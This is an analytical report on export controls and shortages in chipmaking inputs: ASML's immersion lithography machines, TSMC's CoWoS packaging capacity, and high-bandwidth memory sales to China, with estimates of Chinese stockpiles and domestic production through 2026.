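Governments restricted immersion machines in stages based on their overlay, which measures how far each new pattern is misaligned with the one beneath it.

| Date | Government | Immersion machines covered |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, including the NXT:2000i and its successors |
| October 2023 | United States | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, including the NXT:1980i, if meant for advanced chips |
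| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same range of older machines, now under Dutch licensing |
| December 2024 | United States | ASML machines re-exported to China from third countries |

In its October 2023 rule, the United States claimed authority over Dutch machines with any American content. The Dutch rule of September 2024 ended that claim by requiring Dutch licences for the older models. Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023. Without them, Nikon could offer Chinese customers an alternative to ASML's immersion machines.

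In 2022, a ban on DUV sales to China would have cost ASML little revenue, since other customers were waiting for every machine. The US and Dutch governments reached their unpublished agreement in January 2023, shortly before those customers began putting off deliveries. China's share of ASML's immersion sales then rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024, according to Dylan. By then, a complete ban would have forced ASML to find new buyers for most of its immersion machines. It would also have affected ASML's suppliers, on which the company spent €16 billion in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union.

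This dependence seems to have affected the pace and exemptions of Dutch policy more than its direction. Dylan's interviewees largely agreed that the Dutch government would not have imposed the controls when it did without American pressure. The licences of September 2023, which let sales continue for months, also look like a concession to ASML, although the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the number of machines ASML shipped surprised the Dutch government. It revoked some of the licences in January 2024, after American complaints, and extended its controls in September 2024, when sales to China were near their peak.

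American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, because ASML relies on American parts, including EUV light sources made in San Diego. Several unnamed former officials told Dylan they wished they had moved faster. They mostly attributed the delay to the Biden administration's commitment to working with allies, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. These are recollections, though, and the officials may prefer to remember the delay as voluntary.

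Japan has the same commercial interest. Tokyo Electron, the country's largest maker of chip equipment, earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. That gives the Japanese government a reason to be cautious about restricting sales, but the revenue share doesn't show how much this concern influenced officials.

### Sales and supply in 2026

In October 2025, ASML (2025) forecast that its Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026. Sales to China have fallen much less in euros than as a share of ASML's total revenue. The share has fallen mainly because sales elsewhere have grown quickly. China accounted for 36 per cent of revenue in 2024 (about €10.2 billion) and 29.1 per cent in 2025 (about €9.5 billion). For 2026, ASML (2026) expects about 20 per cent, or roughly €8.9 billion at the midpoint of its latest revenue forecast.

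Much of the growth is in EUV machines, which China cannot buy, but other customers have also returned to the older machines. Chinese buyers accounted for about two-thirds of ASML's system sales outside EUV in 2024 and about 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the latter calculated from the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). China's share can't show whether ASML is again leaving Chinese orders unfilled. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) reports that Dassen still describes Chinese demand as strong for 2027 and beyond.

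EUV machines are scarce again, or close to it. ASML expects to ship about 65 of the standard model in 2026. By July it had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027, even though it plans to raise capacity by about 30 per cent that year. It is considering a further 30 per cent increase for 2028. Customers are expanding production of logic and memory chips, and some want to reserve machines for 2030.

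Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, which would be a shortage in the strict sense. A full order book alone doesn't prove a shortage, because each machine takes more than a year to deliver. The article also quotes Christophe Fouquet, ASML's current chief executive, but his remark is weaker evidence because he was describing how customers see demand for their own chips. He also told analysts that customers keep asking for more machines, and chipmakers have been buying upgrades to get more from those they already own.

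### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would end most of the remaining DUV trade. It would ban sales of immersion machines to any buyer in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also apply a presumption of denial to equipment, spare parts and technical support for the factories of five named Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei.

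The MATCH Act's biggest change for machines already in China would be to the rules on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their firms do so. A ban on servicing would gradually reduce the installed machines' output, but it could also backfire. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff and take the equipment apart.

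The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, whose 150-day deadline for allies could be extended by up to 90 days. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on 12 November three House committee chairmen called on Congress to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill. In early December Congress had not yet decided whether to attach it to the defence bill.

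A ban should cost ASML less during the present shortage than it would have in 2024, because other customers could take many of the machines it now sells to China. The company and the Dutch government still oppose one. Other buyers can't replace the income from servicing machines in China, which IO+ puts at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and a law would probably outlast the shortage. China might also retaliate by restricting raw materials, and under decrees it issued in 2026, foreign firms that drop contracts to obey another country's sanctions risk severe punishment.

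ASML also argues that a ban would speed up Chinese competitors. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers supplied more than a quarter of the chipmaking equipment sold in China in 2026, up from less than a tenth in 2021. Lithography machines are harder to replace. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has confirmed that chipmakers are using the Chinese firm SMEE's immersion machine in production, and Fouquet told investors that Chinese rivals had "a very, very long way to go". ASML has an interest in both claims, because the first gives lawmakers a reason to oppose a ban and the second reassures investors. Both could be true if a ban would make Chinese firms try harder without bringing them close to success.

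A DUV ban could also create shortages outside China. Chinese factories make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are common in cars and consumer electronics. The factories could not expand that production without new machines.

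## CoWoS packaging: a shortage that eased and returned, 2023–2026

CoWoS packaging ran short in 2023, became easier to get during 2025 and was short again in 2026. TSMC added most of the new capacity, and the firms that took the orders it couldn't fill were also Taiwanese or American, so cooperating governments could have barred sales to China at any point. A ban would probably have harmed China little after the first year or two, because a Chinese company was learning to do the same work.

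### From interposer to finished package

The interposer is a simple chip with wiring but no processing circuits. To make one, a factory prints metal wiring on a silicon wafer, etches deep holes into it, fills them with copper and grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows. These copper columns, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals through the interposer. The factory then sets logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on top and joins them to the wiring with microscopic metal bumps. It then attaches each assembly to a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to the rest of the computer. Engineers call this 2.5D packaging to distinguish it from 3D packaging, in which processing dies sit on top of one another.

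TSMC mostly uses a 65-nanometre process for the wafer stage of CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Capacity Shortage Challenges AI Chip Demand* (2024). That process is several generations older than the ones TSMC uses for the logic dies. Packaging therefore doesn't need EUV machines or even the immersion DUV machines that the Dutch government restricts.

CoWoS packaging was scarce in 2023 because demand had grown faster than TSMC could install tools. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that demand had tripled in a year and that the company could meet about 80 per cent of its customers' needs. He blamed "the shortage of our CoWoS capacity", not a shortage of chips, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC* reports. J.P. Morgan traced the problem to the interposer, whose through-silicon vias are complicated to make. The precision tools took a long time to arrive, and those already installed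 had to stop regularly for cleaning and inspection.

Liu expected relief in a year and a half, or about March 2025. TSMC was adding tools to its existing packaging plants and expected to double capacity by the end of 2024. It also announced a $2.9 billion packaging plant at Tongluo in Taiwan, but production there would not start until 2027, too late to help with the first shortage.

### Capacity from 2022 to 2027

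TSMC publishes growth rates for CoWoS capacity, while the monthly figures come from equipment makers, analysts and the Taiwanese press. In May 2026 the company forecast that capacity would grow by more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce, which amounts to at least a nineteenfold increase. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, the growth forecast implies that it was about 10,600 or fewer in 2022.

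| Year | TSMC's capacity, wafers a month | State of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,600 or fewer (calculated) | Before the jump in AI demand |
| 2023 | 15,000 to 20,000 (calculated) | About 80% of needs met in September |
| 2024 | 30,000 to 40,000 | Short, and the main limit on AI chips by the end of the year |
| 2025 | 70,000 to 80,000 | Short at first, then easing |
| 2026 | 106,000 to 140,000 | Short by about 20% in June |
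| 2027 | 200,000 to 260,000 (targets and forecasts) | Forecasts differ |

The 2023 figure is half the 2024 figure, in line with TSMC's plan to double capacity. For 2024 and 2025, the lower numbers come from equipment makers quoted in Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), and the higher ones from supply-chain estimates that TechPowerUp reported in October 2024. The 80,000 figure for 2025 was a forecast at the time.

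Estimates for 2026 differ, partly because they seem to measure different things. The equipment makers say TSMC originally planned to reach 110,000 wafers a month by the end of the year and will instead pass 130,000. In March, Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC put the target at 125,000. Tom's Hardware published the lowest figure, "over 106,000", in October. That figure may be an average for the whole year, since a steady climb from 70,000 or 80,000 to 130,000 would average 100,000 to 105,000.

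The same distinction helps reconcile the estimates for 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes that figure to "market chatter". Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000, and Eastmoney's more optimistic sources expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of the year. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to want 2.165 million wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month. A climb from 130,000 to 227,000 a month over the year would average almost exactly that, so the estimates are compatible if the higher ones describe the end of the year. They also suggest that TSMC is planning to meet the demand it can foresee, with little spare capacity.

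### Relief in 2025 and a second shortage

Epoch AI infers that the shortage eased in 2025 from the four big American designers' share of CoWoS output, which fell from nearly all to between 80 and 85 per cent. This evidence is indirect, because the share could also have fallen if designers couldn't get enough HBM, which was becoming scarce, and so needed less packaging. Still, TSMC roughly doubled capacity that year, and the timing is close to what Liu had predicted.

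The shortage soon returned, and by June 2026 supply was about 20 per cent below demand, according to investors cited in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). This percentage shortfall was about the same as in September 2023, but TSMC could now package several times as many wafers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" in July, and it was still short in September, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

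Part of the reason is that server processors and the custom AI chips of firms such as Google and Amazon now compete for the same advanced packaging lines. Packages have also grown larger. The industry measures an interposer in reticles, one reticle being the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. According to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, TSMC now mass-produces interposers of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028. A standard wafer has the area for about 27 interposers of three reticles but only 15 of 5.5, before any waste at the round edge. Moving from the smaller size to the larger therefore takes almost twice as many wafers for the same number of packages, so the number of finished chips grows more slowly than the number of wafers per month.

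The investors cited in June expected the gap to narrow to about 10 per cent by the end of 2026. TrendForce's own analysts thought in June that the severe shortage would begin to ease by 2027. In November they still described packaging capacity as tight and predicted price rises for 2027, according to udn's *2027科技產業大預測／晶圓代工產業產值年增逾30% 價格普遍調漲*. TrendForce's two forecasts can both be right if the shortage eases without ending.

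The Taiwanese newspaper China Times puts TSMC's unconfirmed price rise at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*. An earlier press report put the existing price at about $10,000 a wafer, roughly what TSMC charges for a 7-nanometre wafer, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). If both reports are right, the increase would add about $70 to $130 to the cost of a 5.5-reticle package, a small sum for an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

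### Who owns the new capacity

TSMC did about 90 per cent of this packaging in 2025, on Akimitsu's figures, and its share is likely to fall as other firms take its overflow. udn's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a DIGITIMES forecast that customers will order 466,000 wafers of similar packaging in 2027 from ASE, a Taiwanese company, and Amkor, an American one. Both are outsourced assembly and test firms, which package chips that others have made. Their orders would be 5.5 times those of 2026, mostly for server processors from AMD and Nvidia that TSMC lacks the capacity to package. If TSMC, ASE and Amkor were the whole market, TSMC's share in 2027 would be 82 per cent.

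TrendForce's June figures suggest a much faster shift. They add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new outside capacity in 2026 to TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000, which would leave TSMC with only 67 to 74 per cent of the total. DIGITIMES, however, implies that ASE and Amkor will receive orders for only about 85,000 wafers in the whole of 2026, or 7,000 a month. It expects their combined capacity to be 65,000 a month at the end of 2027. TrendForce may therefore be counting plants that are still under construction, or lines that do only some of the steps.

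Intel also offers relief through its EMIB method, which replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027 and Google to use it for a later processor in 2028. Wei suggested in October 2026 that TSMC would help customers who chose Intel and then ran short, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. GlobalFoundries, another American manufacturer, will make interposers for TSMC in the United States from 2028 under a five-year, $2 billion contract.

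This expansion helps a designer who wants to bargain with TSMC. If TSMC's share fell from 90 to 82 per cent, its contribution to the HHI would fall from 8,100 to about 6,800. A barred Chinese designer gains nothing, because Taipei and Washington can apply export controls to ASE, Amkor, Intel and GlobalFoundries as readily as to TSMC. As in the invented example, expansion by the coalition's own firms ends a shortage without adding supply from outside the coalition.

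### What Chinese packagers can do

Most of the outside supply in packaging comes from one company, SJ Semiconductor, in the eastern Chinese city of Jiangyin. It had about 85 per cent of China's market for 2.5D packaging in 2024 and about 8 per cent of the world's, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). If it sold only in China, those shares imply that the Chinese market was a little over 9 per cent of the world's and that Chinese buyers already got most of their 2.5D packaging from a domestic firm.

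SMIC founded SJ Semiconductor in 2014 with JCET, China's largest packaging firm. According to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026), SMIC sold its stake in 2021, and observers widely saw the sale as an attempt to protect SJ Semiconductor from American restrictions, but SMIC and SJ Semiconductor still work closely together. Packages that combine several dies accounted for 5.3 per cent of SJ Semiconductor's revenue in 2022 and more than 56 per cent by the middle of 2025. The Star attributes the growth to Chinese AI chip designers looking for an alternative to CoWoS.

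Revenue from that business grew from about 87 million yuan in all of 2022 to 1.8 billion yuan, or roughly $270 million, in the first half of 2026. At the price TSMC reportedly charges, $270 million would pay for about 4,400 wafers a month, or about 4 per cent of TSMC's volume. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because SJ Semiconductor may charge less and the revenue includes simpler kinds of multi-chip package.

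SJ Semiconductor's half-year report to investors, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), claims that the company is not a generation behind the world's leaders in 2.5D packaging, but the company's own technical figures show that it still trails them by a smaller margin.

| | SJ Semiconductor | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest silicon interposer in mass production | about 3 reticles | 5.5 reticles |
| Next step | 6 reticles with silicon bridges, process developed | 9 reticles in development, 14 planned for 2028 |

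SJ Semiconductor has shown that it can build the six-reticle package but has not yet mass-produced it. Wei told investors in October that he did not believe anyone but TSMC could produce five-reticle packages, and TSMC reports that more than 98 per cent of its largest packages work. SJ Semiconductor gives no comparable yield. A Chinese designer can still build an accelerator in a three-reticle package, with less silicon and memory in each, and join more packages together to make up the difference.

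SJ Semiconductor's process uses ordinary steps from older chipmaking, such as etching, metal deposition, copper plating and polishing. The company says it is qualifying local suppliers of equipment and materials as part of its research programme, which suggests it still buys some of both abroad. A coalition that wanted to limit Chinese packaging would therefore have had more effect by withholding tools than by refusing to package Chinese chips. But tools for 65-nanometre work are harder to control than EUV machines because many factories that make ordinary chips also use them.

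Chinese packaging companies are also adding capacity. SJ Semiconductor began building two plants in May and June 2026, at a planned cost of 19.8 billion yuan, or about $2.9 billion. JCET is speeding up mass production of its own multi-chip packaging, and Tongfu has gained experience by working for AMD.

### Huawei's processors

Huawei's Ascend processors use HBM, so they also need this kind of packaging. Chinese factories can do it, but SJ Semiconductor's disclosures don't establish who packages the Ascend processors. Its prospectus identifies its largest customer only as "customer A", whose share of revenue rose from 41 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in the first half of 2025. Huawei is an obvious candidate because it is China's leading designer of AI processors, but the figures would fit any large designer whose orders grew quickly.

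Dependence on one customer also makes it hard to tell what limits Chinese packaging. SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip revenue grew by only 2.6 per cent between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, although demand for Chinese AI chips was strong. The company says core materials for these packages are in tight supply, but does not name them or attribute the slow growth to them. A shortage of logic dies or HBM to package, or production lines already at full capacity, would have the same effect.

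### Was packaging ever a good place to deny China?

Packaging was one of the easier AI chip inputs for China to replace. The best time for a ban would have been around 2022, when SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip business was tiny and TSMC was not yet turning customers away. When CoWoS became scarce in 2023, Chinese designers might not have obtained much of it even without a ban. By 2024, a domestic firm was doing most of the packaging China needed.

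China was self-sufficient in packaging partly because it needed so little. American controls had already cut Chinese designers off from TSMC's most capable AI dies, and without good dies and HBM there is less to package. If China could make or buy several times as many dies, packaging capacity might limit its chip output for a while, and a ban on foreign packaging would then hurt it. TSMC's 90 per cent share of world output is not evidence of whether China has reached that point.

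Packaging also helps China get around the lithography controls. SJ Semiconductor describes multi-chip packaging as the most practical way for China to build powerful processors with domestic manufacturing processes, since designers can combine several dies from an older process in one package. The company has an interest in saying so, but Chinese designers have released products built this way. A government that had foreseen this in 2020 or 2021 would have had a reason to restrict packaging tools, even if it expected no shortage.

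### The January 2025 foundry rule

American regulators gave packaging firms a role in the controls as inspectors. On 15 January 2025, BIS issued a rule on due diligence by foundries, the contract factories that make chips to other firms' designs. The rule was intended to prevent diversion to China, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025). It took effect on 16 January, and companies had until 31 January to comply with the main changes.

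BIS was worried about designers who disguise their orders. A front company can ask an overseas foundry for dies that look harmless, then have another firm combine them with HBM into an AI processor. The foundry doesn't see the finished product, but the packager does. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the rule put a broader licence requirement on both foundries and packagers.

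As issued, the rule required foundries to presume that any logic die made on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process was destined for a controlled AI chip. A foundry could rebut the presumption if a packager on a BIS-approved list packaged the die and confirmed that the finished chip contained fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if the designer was on a separate list of approved or authorised designers. BIS had vetted the listed companies as unlikely to divert chips, according to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Administration Regulations for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, and foundries making controlled chips had to send BIS quarterly reports.

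The rule did not limit how many wafers a packager could process for Chinese customers, and an approved packager could keep serving a Chinese designer whose chips fell below the threshold. The checks work equally well whether CoWoS is plentiful or scarce. They depend on foundries obeying American rules, because a foundry has to refuse a suspicious order before any packager receives the die. SMIC can send the dies it makes to SJ Semiconductor without involving an approved packager.

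## High-bandwidth memory: an export ban followed by a global shortage

The United States banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024, while Samsung still had millions of stacks to sell there. A worldwide HBM shortage then developed during 2025. Chinese chip designers got through that year largely on memory they had bought before the ban, so the ban and the shortage began to hurt them at about the same time. It is therefore hard to tell how much each contributes to China's current lack of HBM.

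### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defines the controlled memory by how fast a stack moves data for its size:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second / area in square millimetres

Any stack with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China. A stack covering 100 square millimetres would therefore need one if its bandwidth exceeded 200 gigabytes per second. BIS based the limit on density rather than bandwidth alone so that designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

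According to BIS, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the controls as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation. The text of the rule is broader, which matters because most of the Samsung memory that China had stockpiled was HBM2E.

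The licence requirement covers Korean manufacturers under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, because they make HBM with American tools. Officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and with a presumption of approval for foreign companies' operations there. A Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by taking delivery in a third country, because a seller who knows the buyer's identity needs a licence for that sale too.

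The rule does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor. Other American rules cover the finished chip, so licences for Nvidia's H200 processor also cover its HBM. Companies from the United States and listed partner countries may send slower HBM, with a density below 3.3, to packaging plants in China without a licence if the finished chips fall below the American performance limits. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly from the exporter, and the exporter must account for the stacks. If the count is off by more than 1 per cent, the exporter must stop shipments until it has explained the difference or reported it to BIS. A temporary general licence, valid until 31 December 2026, covers some HBM sent to China for products that non-Chinese companies will use elsewhere.

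The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but HBM sellers did not have to comply until 31 December.

### The last month of legal sales

Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that December, worth about $1.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is about $200 a stack. Chinese buyers had time to prepare because American officials had been signalling the controls for nine months, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) notes.

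According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung had 7 million stacks to spare because it had failed to win a place in the supply chains for Western AI chips and had sold to Chinese customers instead. It would not have had them to spare in a severe shortage, but packaging was then the main limit on American chip production, and the HBM shortage came later. China could therefore buy a lot of HBM when the ban arrived, though mostly of an older kind that leading American designers no longer wanted.

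Three sources put China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, but they disagree about where it came from and who held it.

| Source | Before December 2024 | During December 2024 | Who held the stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 4.4 million directly from Samsung (calculated) | 7 million from Samsung | China as a whole |
| AI Frontiers | 6 million from Samsung | 7 million from Samsung | Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies |
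| Epoch AI | No breakdown in its stockpile model | No breakdown in its stockpile model | Huawei, about 80 per cent |

Patel and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.6 million stacks to other suppliers and routes. Adding them to the 4.4 million gives the 6 million that AI Frontiers credits to Samsung, so AI Frontiers probably counted them as Samsung's too. SemiAnalysis's earlier article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* assigned all 13 million stacks to Huawei. The later attribution to China as a whole is more plausible, since other Chinese designers also needed HBM. Epoch AI and AI Frontiers both appear to have relied on SemiAnalysis's count, so the shared total is weaker evidence than independent counts would be.

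Huawei's main AI processor in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks. The stockpile of 13 million stacks was enough for about 1.6 million of these processors if none failed in packaging, and the December shipments alone were enough for 875,000. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend processors of all kinds in 2025, so the four weeks between announcement and compliance gave China roughly a year's supply.

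Epoch AI has also estimated, in a study of Huawei's chip production, how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that 80 per cent of packages work. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used the stockpile to make about 300,000 Ascend 910B chips with four stacks each and 610,000 of the 910C with eight:

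stacks used = (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.8 = 7.6 million

That left 2.8 million stacks, enough for another 280,000 Ascend 910C chips. Patel and colleagues had expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. They also estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascend chips that year instead of 805,000. If Huawei still had millions of stacks at the end of 2025, it was either saving memory for 2026 or short of something else as well.

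### How HBM became scarce

The share of the world's HBM going to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept rising. Epoch AI estimates that they took nearly all of it in the second half of the year. Part of the jump came from the export ban, because removing Chinese buyers raises other buyers' share even without a shortage.

The shortage seems to have set in later than the first jump in share. In July 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 15* reported industry talk of bloated HBM inventories and described emerging pressure on prices. Some suppliers may therefore have had HBM to sell six months after China lost legal access to it. But in the last quarter of 2025, the price of ordinary DRAM rose by about 50 per cent, largely because manufacturers were moving production to HBM, according to AI Frontiers.

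American demand affected the availability of HBM far more than the ban did. The four American designers spent about $20 billion more on HBM in 2025 than in 2024. Nvidia's B300 processor has 288 gigabytes of it, twice as much as the H200. China's entire stockpile would have cost about $2.6 billion at Samsung's December price, so the memory freed by the ban could meet only a small part of the new demand.

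Permitted buyers are changing their products to use less HBM. SK Hynix said on its third-quarter 2026 earnings call that some customers had altered their specifications and that shorter stacks yield more units from the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. According to early reports, Nvidia planned to give its Rubin Ultra processor about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. It is now considering versions with as little as 192. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines in them. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites industry forecasts that memory shortages could last through at least 2027.

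### What China might have bought without the ban

The ban almost certainly caused the fall in Chinese purchases in January 2025. Samsung had shipped millions of stacks the month before, supply had not yet run out, and the ban's compliance date had passed. Some HBM has since reached China through diversion, but Epoch AI calls its estimate of the amount highly speculative.

How much HBM China would have received in 2026 without the export ban depends on how suppliers would have treated Chinese customers during the shortage. Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese factories could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910C processors in 2026 if they had the HBM to go with them. At 128 gigabytes each, those processors would need about 640 million gigabytes. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world will produce around 3.2 billion gigabytes of usable HBM this year, so Huawei alone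 would have wanted a fifth of the supply.

The sellers could not have met that demand in full. SK Hynix has said its customers want more than twice what it can supply. If suppliers had met half of every customer's order, Huawei would have got enough HBM for about 2.5 million processors. If they had served Chinese customers last, it would have got almost none. On these rough figures, the ban reduces Huawei's new HBM supply in 2026 by between almost nothing and enough for 2.5 million processors. If HBM were plentiful, the reduction could be enough for as many as 5 million.

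The result is plausibly well above zero, because Chinese designers are willing to pay a high price and Samsung already had a large business with them. But Samsung needs that business less now. It had 33 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, behind SK Hynix with 50 and ahead of Micron with 18, according to Counterpoint figures in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It is also selling HBM4, a newer generation, and has sent samples of the next version to major customers. Without the ban, Samsung might have kept more lines running for Chinese buyers, or all three firms might have built more capacity in expectation of Chinese orders. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so nobody can say precisely how much of China's present shortfall comes from the ban and how much from the shortage.

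### The price of HBM for permitted and barred buyers

A gap between what Chinese and other buyers pay is a better sign of the ban's effect than a high price, because a worldwide shortage raises prices for everyone. Samsung's last legal sales to China worked out to about $12.50 a gigabyte, if each stack held 16 gigabytes, as Epoch AI assumes. Chinese chipmakers buying through unofficial channels now pay up to several times more than usual, according to two people quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

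Even the gap between what Chinese firms and permitted buyers pay for HBM includes more than the effect of the ban. Large permitted customers buy under long-term agreements, while a Chinese firm buying unofficially pays extra for small amounts at short notice and for the seller's legal risk. A permitted buyer who needed more HBM at short notice would also pay more than the contract price. The ban accounts only for the difference between what that buyer would pay and what the Chinese firm pays, and no public source gives both prices.

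HBM accounts for about half the cost of producing an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers. If a designer had to pay three times the normal price for all its HBM, the chip would cost twice as much to make. The Chinese designers Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs made it harder for them to increase output.

These increases are smaller than the unofficial price of HBM alone would suggest. The companies may be using cheaper memory from stockpiles or Chinese factories for most of their chips, or accepting lower profits. Memory has also become more expensive outside China, so the ban can't explain the whole increase. Chip prices also don't reflect the processors that Chinese firms couldn't build because they were unable to get HBM at any price.

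### China's own HBM

CXMT is the main Chinese company trying to make HBM. According to AI Frontiers, at the start of 2026 it was making HBM2, the second generation, which South Korean firms first produced in 2016. It then moved towards HBM3, which put it three or four years behind the market leaders. It has since sent samples of HBM3E, the next version, to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026.

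The Standard reports that only about 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E chips work, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. These figures come from unnamed people, and neither company has confirmed them. If they are right, CXMT would have to process 2.3 to 3.5 times as much material to get the same number of working chips. CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests, and one of Reuters' sources expects it to cost more than foreign equivalents.

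Estimates of China's total HBM production in 2026 vary widely.

| Source | Date | HBM stacks | AI processors they could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | About 2 million | 250,000 to 300,000, with eight stacks each |
| AI Frontiers | February 2026 | About 7 million | About 600,000, with eight stacks each |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | About 1 million in Huawei's finished chips (calculated) | 240,000, with four larger stacks each |

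AI Frontiers calls its 7 million units "dies", but its arithmetic treats them as complete stacks. Seven million single dies would fill far fewer processors. Epoch AI's figure is low partly because it allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip, so most of the capacity CXMT adds late in 2026 will not count until 2027. The figure also excludes HBM for other Chinese designers, which Epoch AI assumes is a quarter of CXMT's output.

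All three estimates may be too high. Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT's share prospectus lists no HBM project. Nobody has confirmed production at XMC, a smaller firm in Wuhan that has been building an HBM line since February 2024. A CXMT packaging plant in Shanghai, costing at least $2.5 billion, should open around the end of the year with capacity for about 30,000 units a month.

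Huawei designs what it calls its own HBM, but has not said who manufactures it. Its Ascend 950PR processor went on sale in March 2026 in a card with 112 gigabytes of this memory. Epoch AI doubts that the memory is HBM in the usual sense. The processor moves data to and from memory at half the speed of the older 910C. In a picture said to show the processor, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably used something closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities.

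That memory is a workable substitute for HBM in part of an AI model's work. When answering a question, the model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of computing but relatively little movement of data. It then produces the answer piece by piece, reading its stored parameters from memory again for each piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and reserves scarce HBM for another version, the 950DT, which handles the second.

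| Memory in Huawei's processors | Estimated number made in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM obtained by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM obtained in 2026 | 80,000 |

The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates, which total 1.5 million processors, almost twice the number for 2025. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They underestimated how many chips Huawei would build with slower memory, which they considered unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them on a large scale. Their prediction is more accurate for processors with HBM. Epoch AI estimates only 750,000 of these, most of which still use foreign memory.

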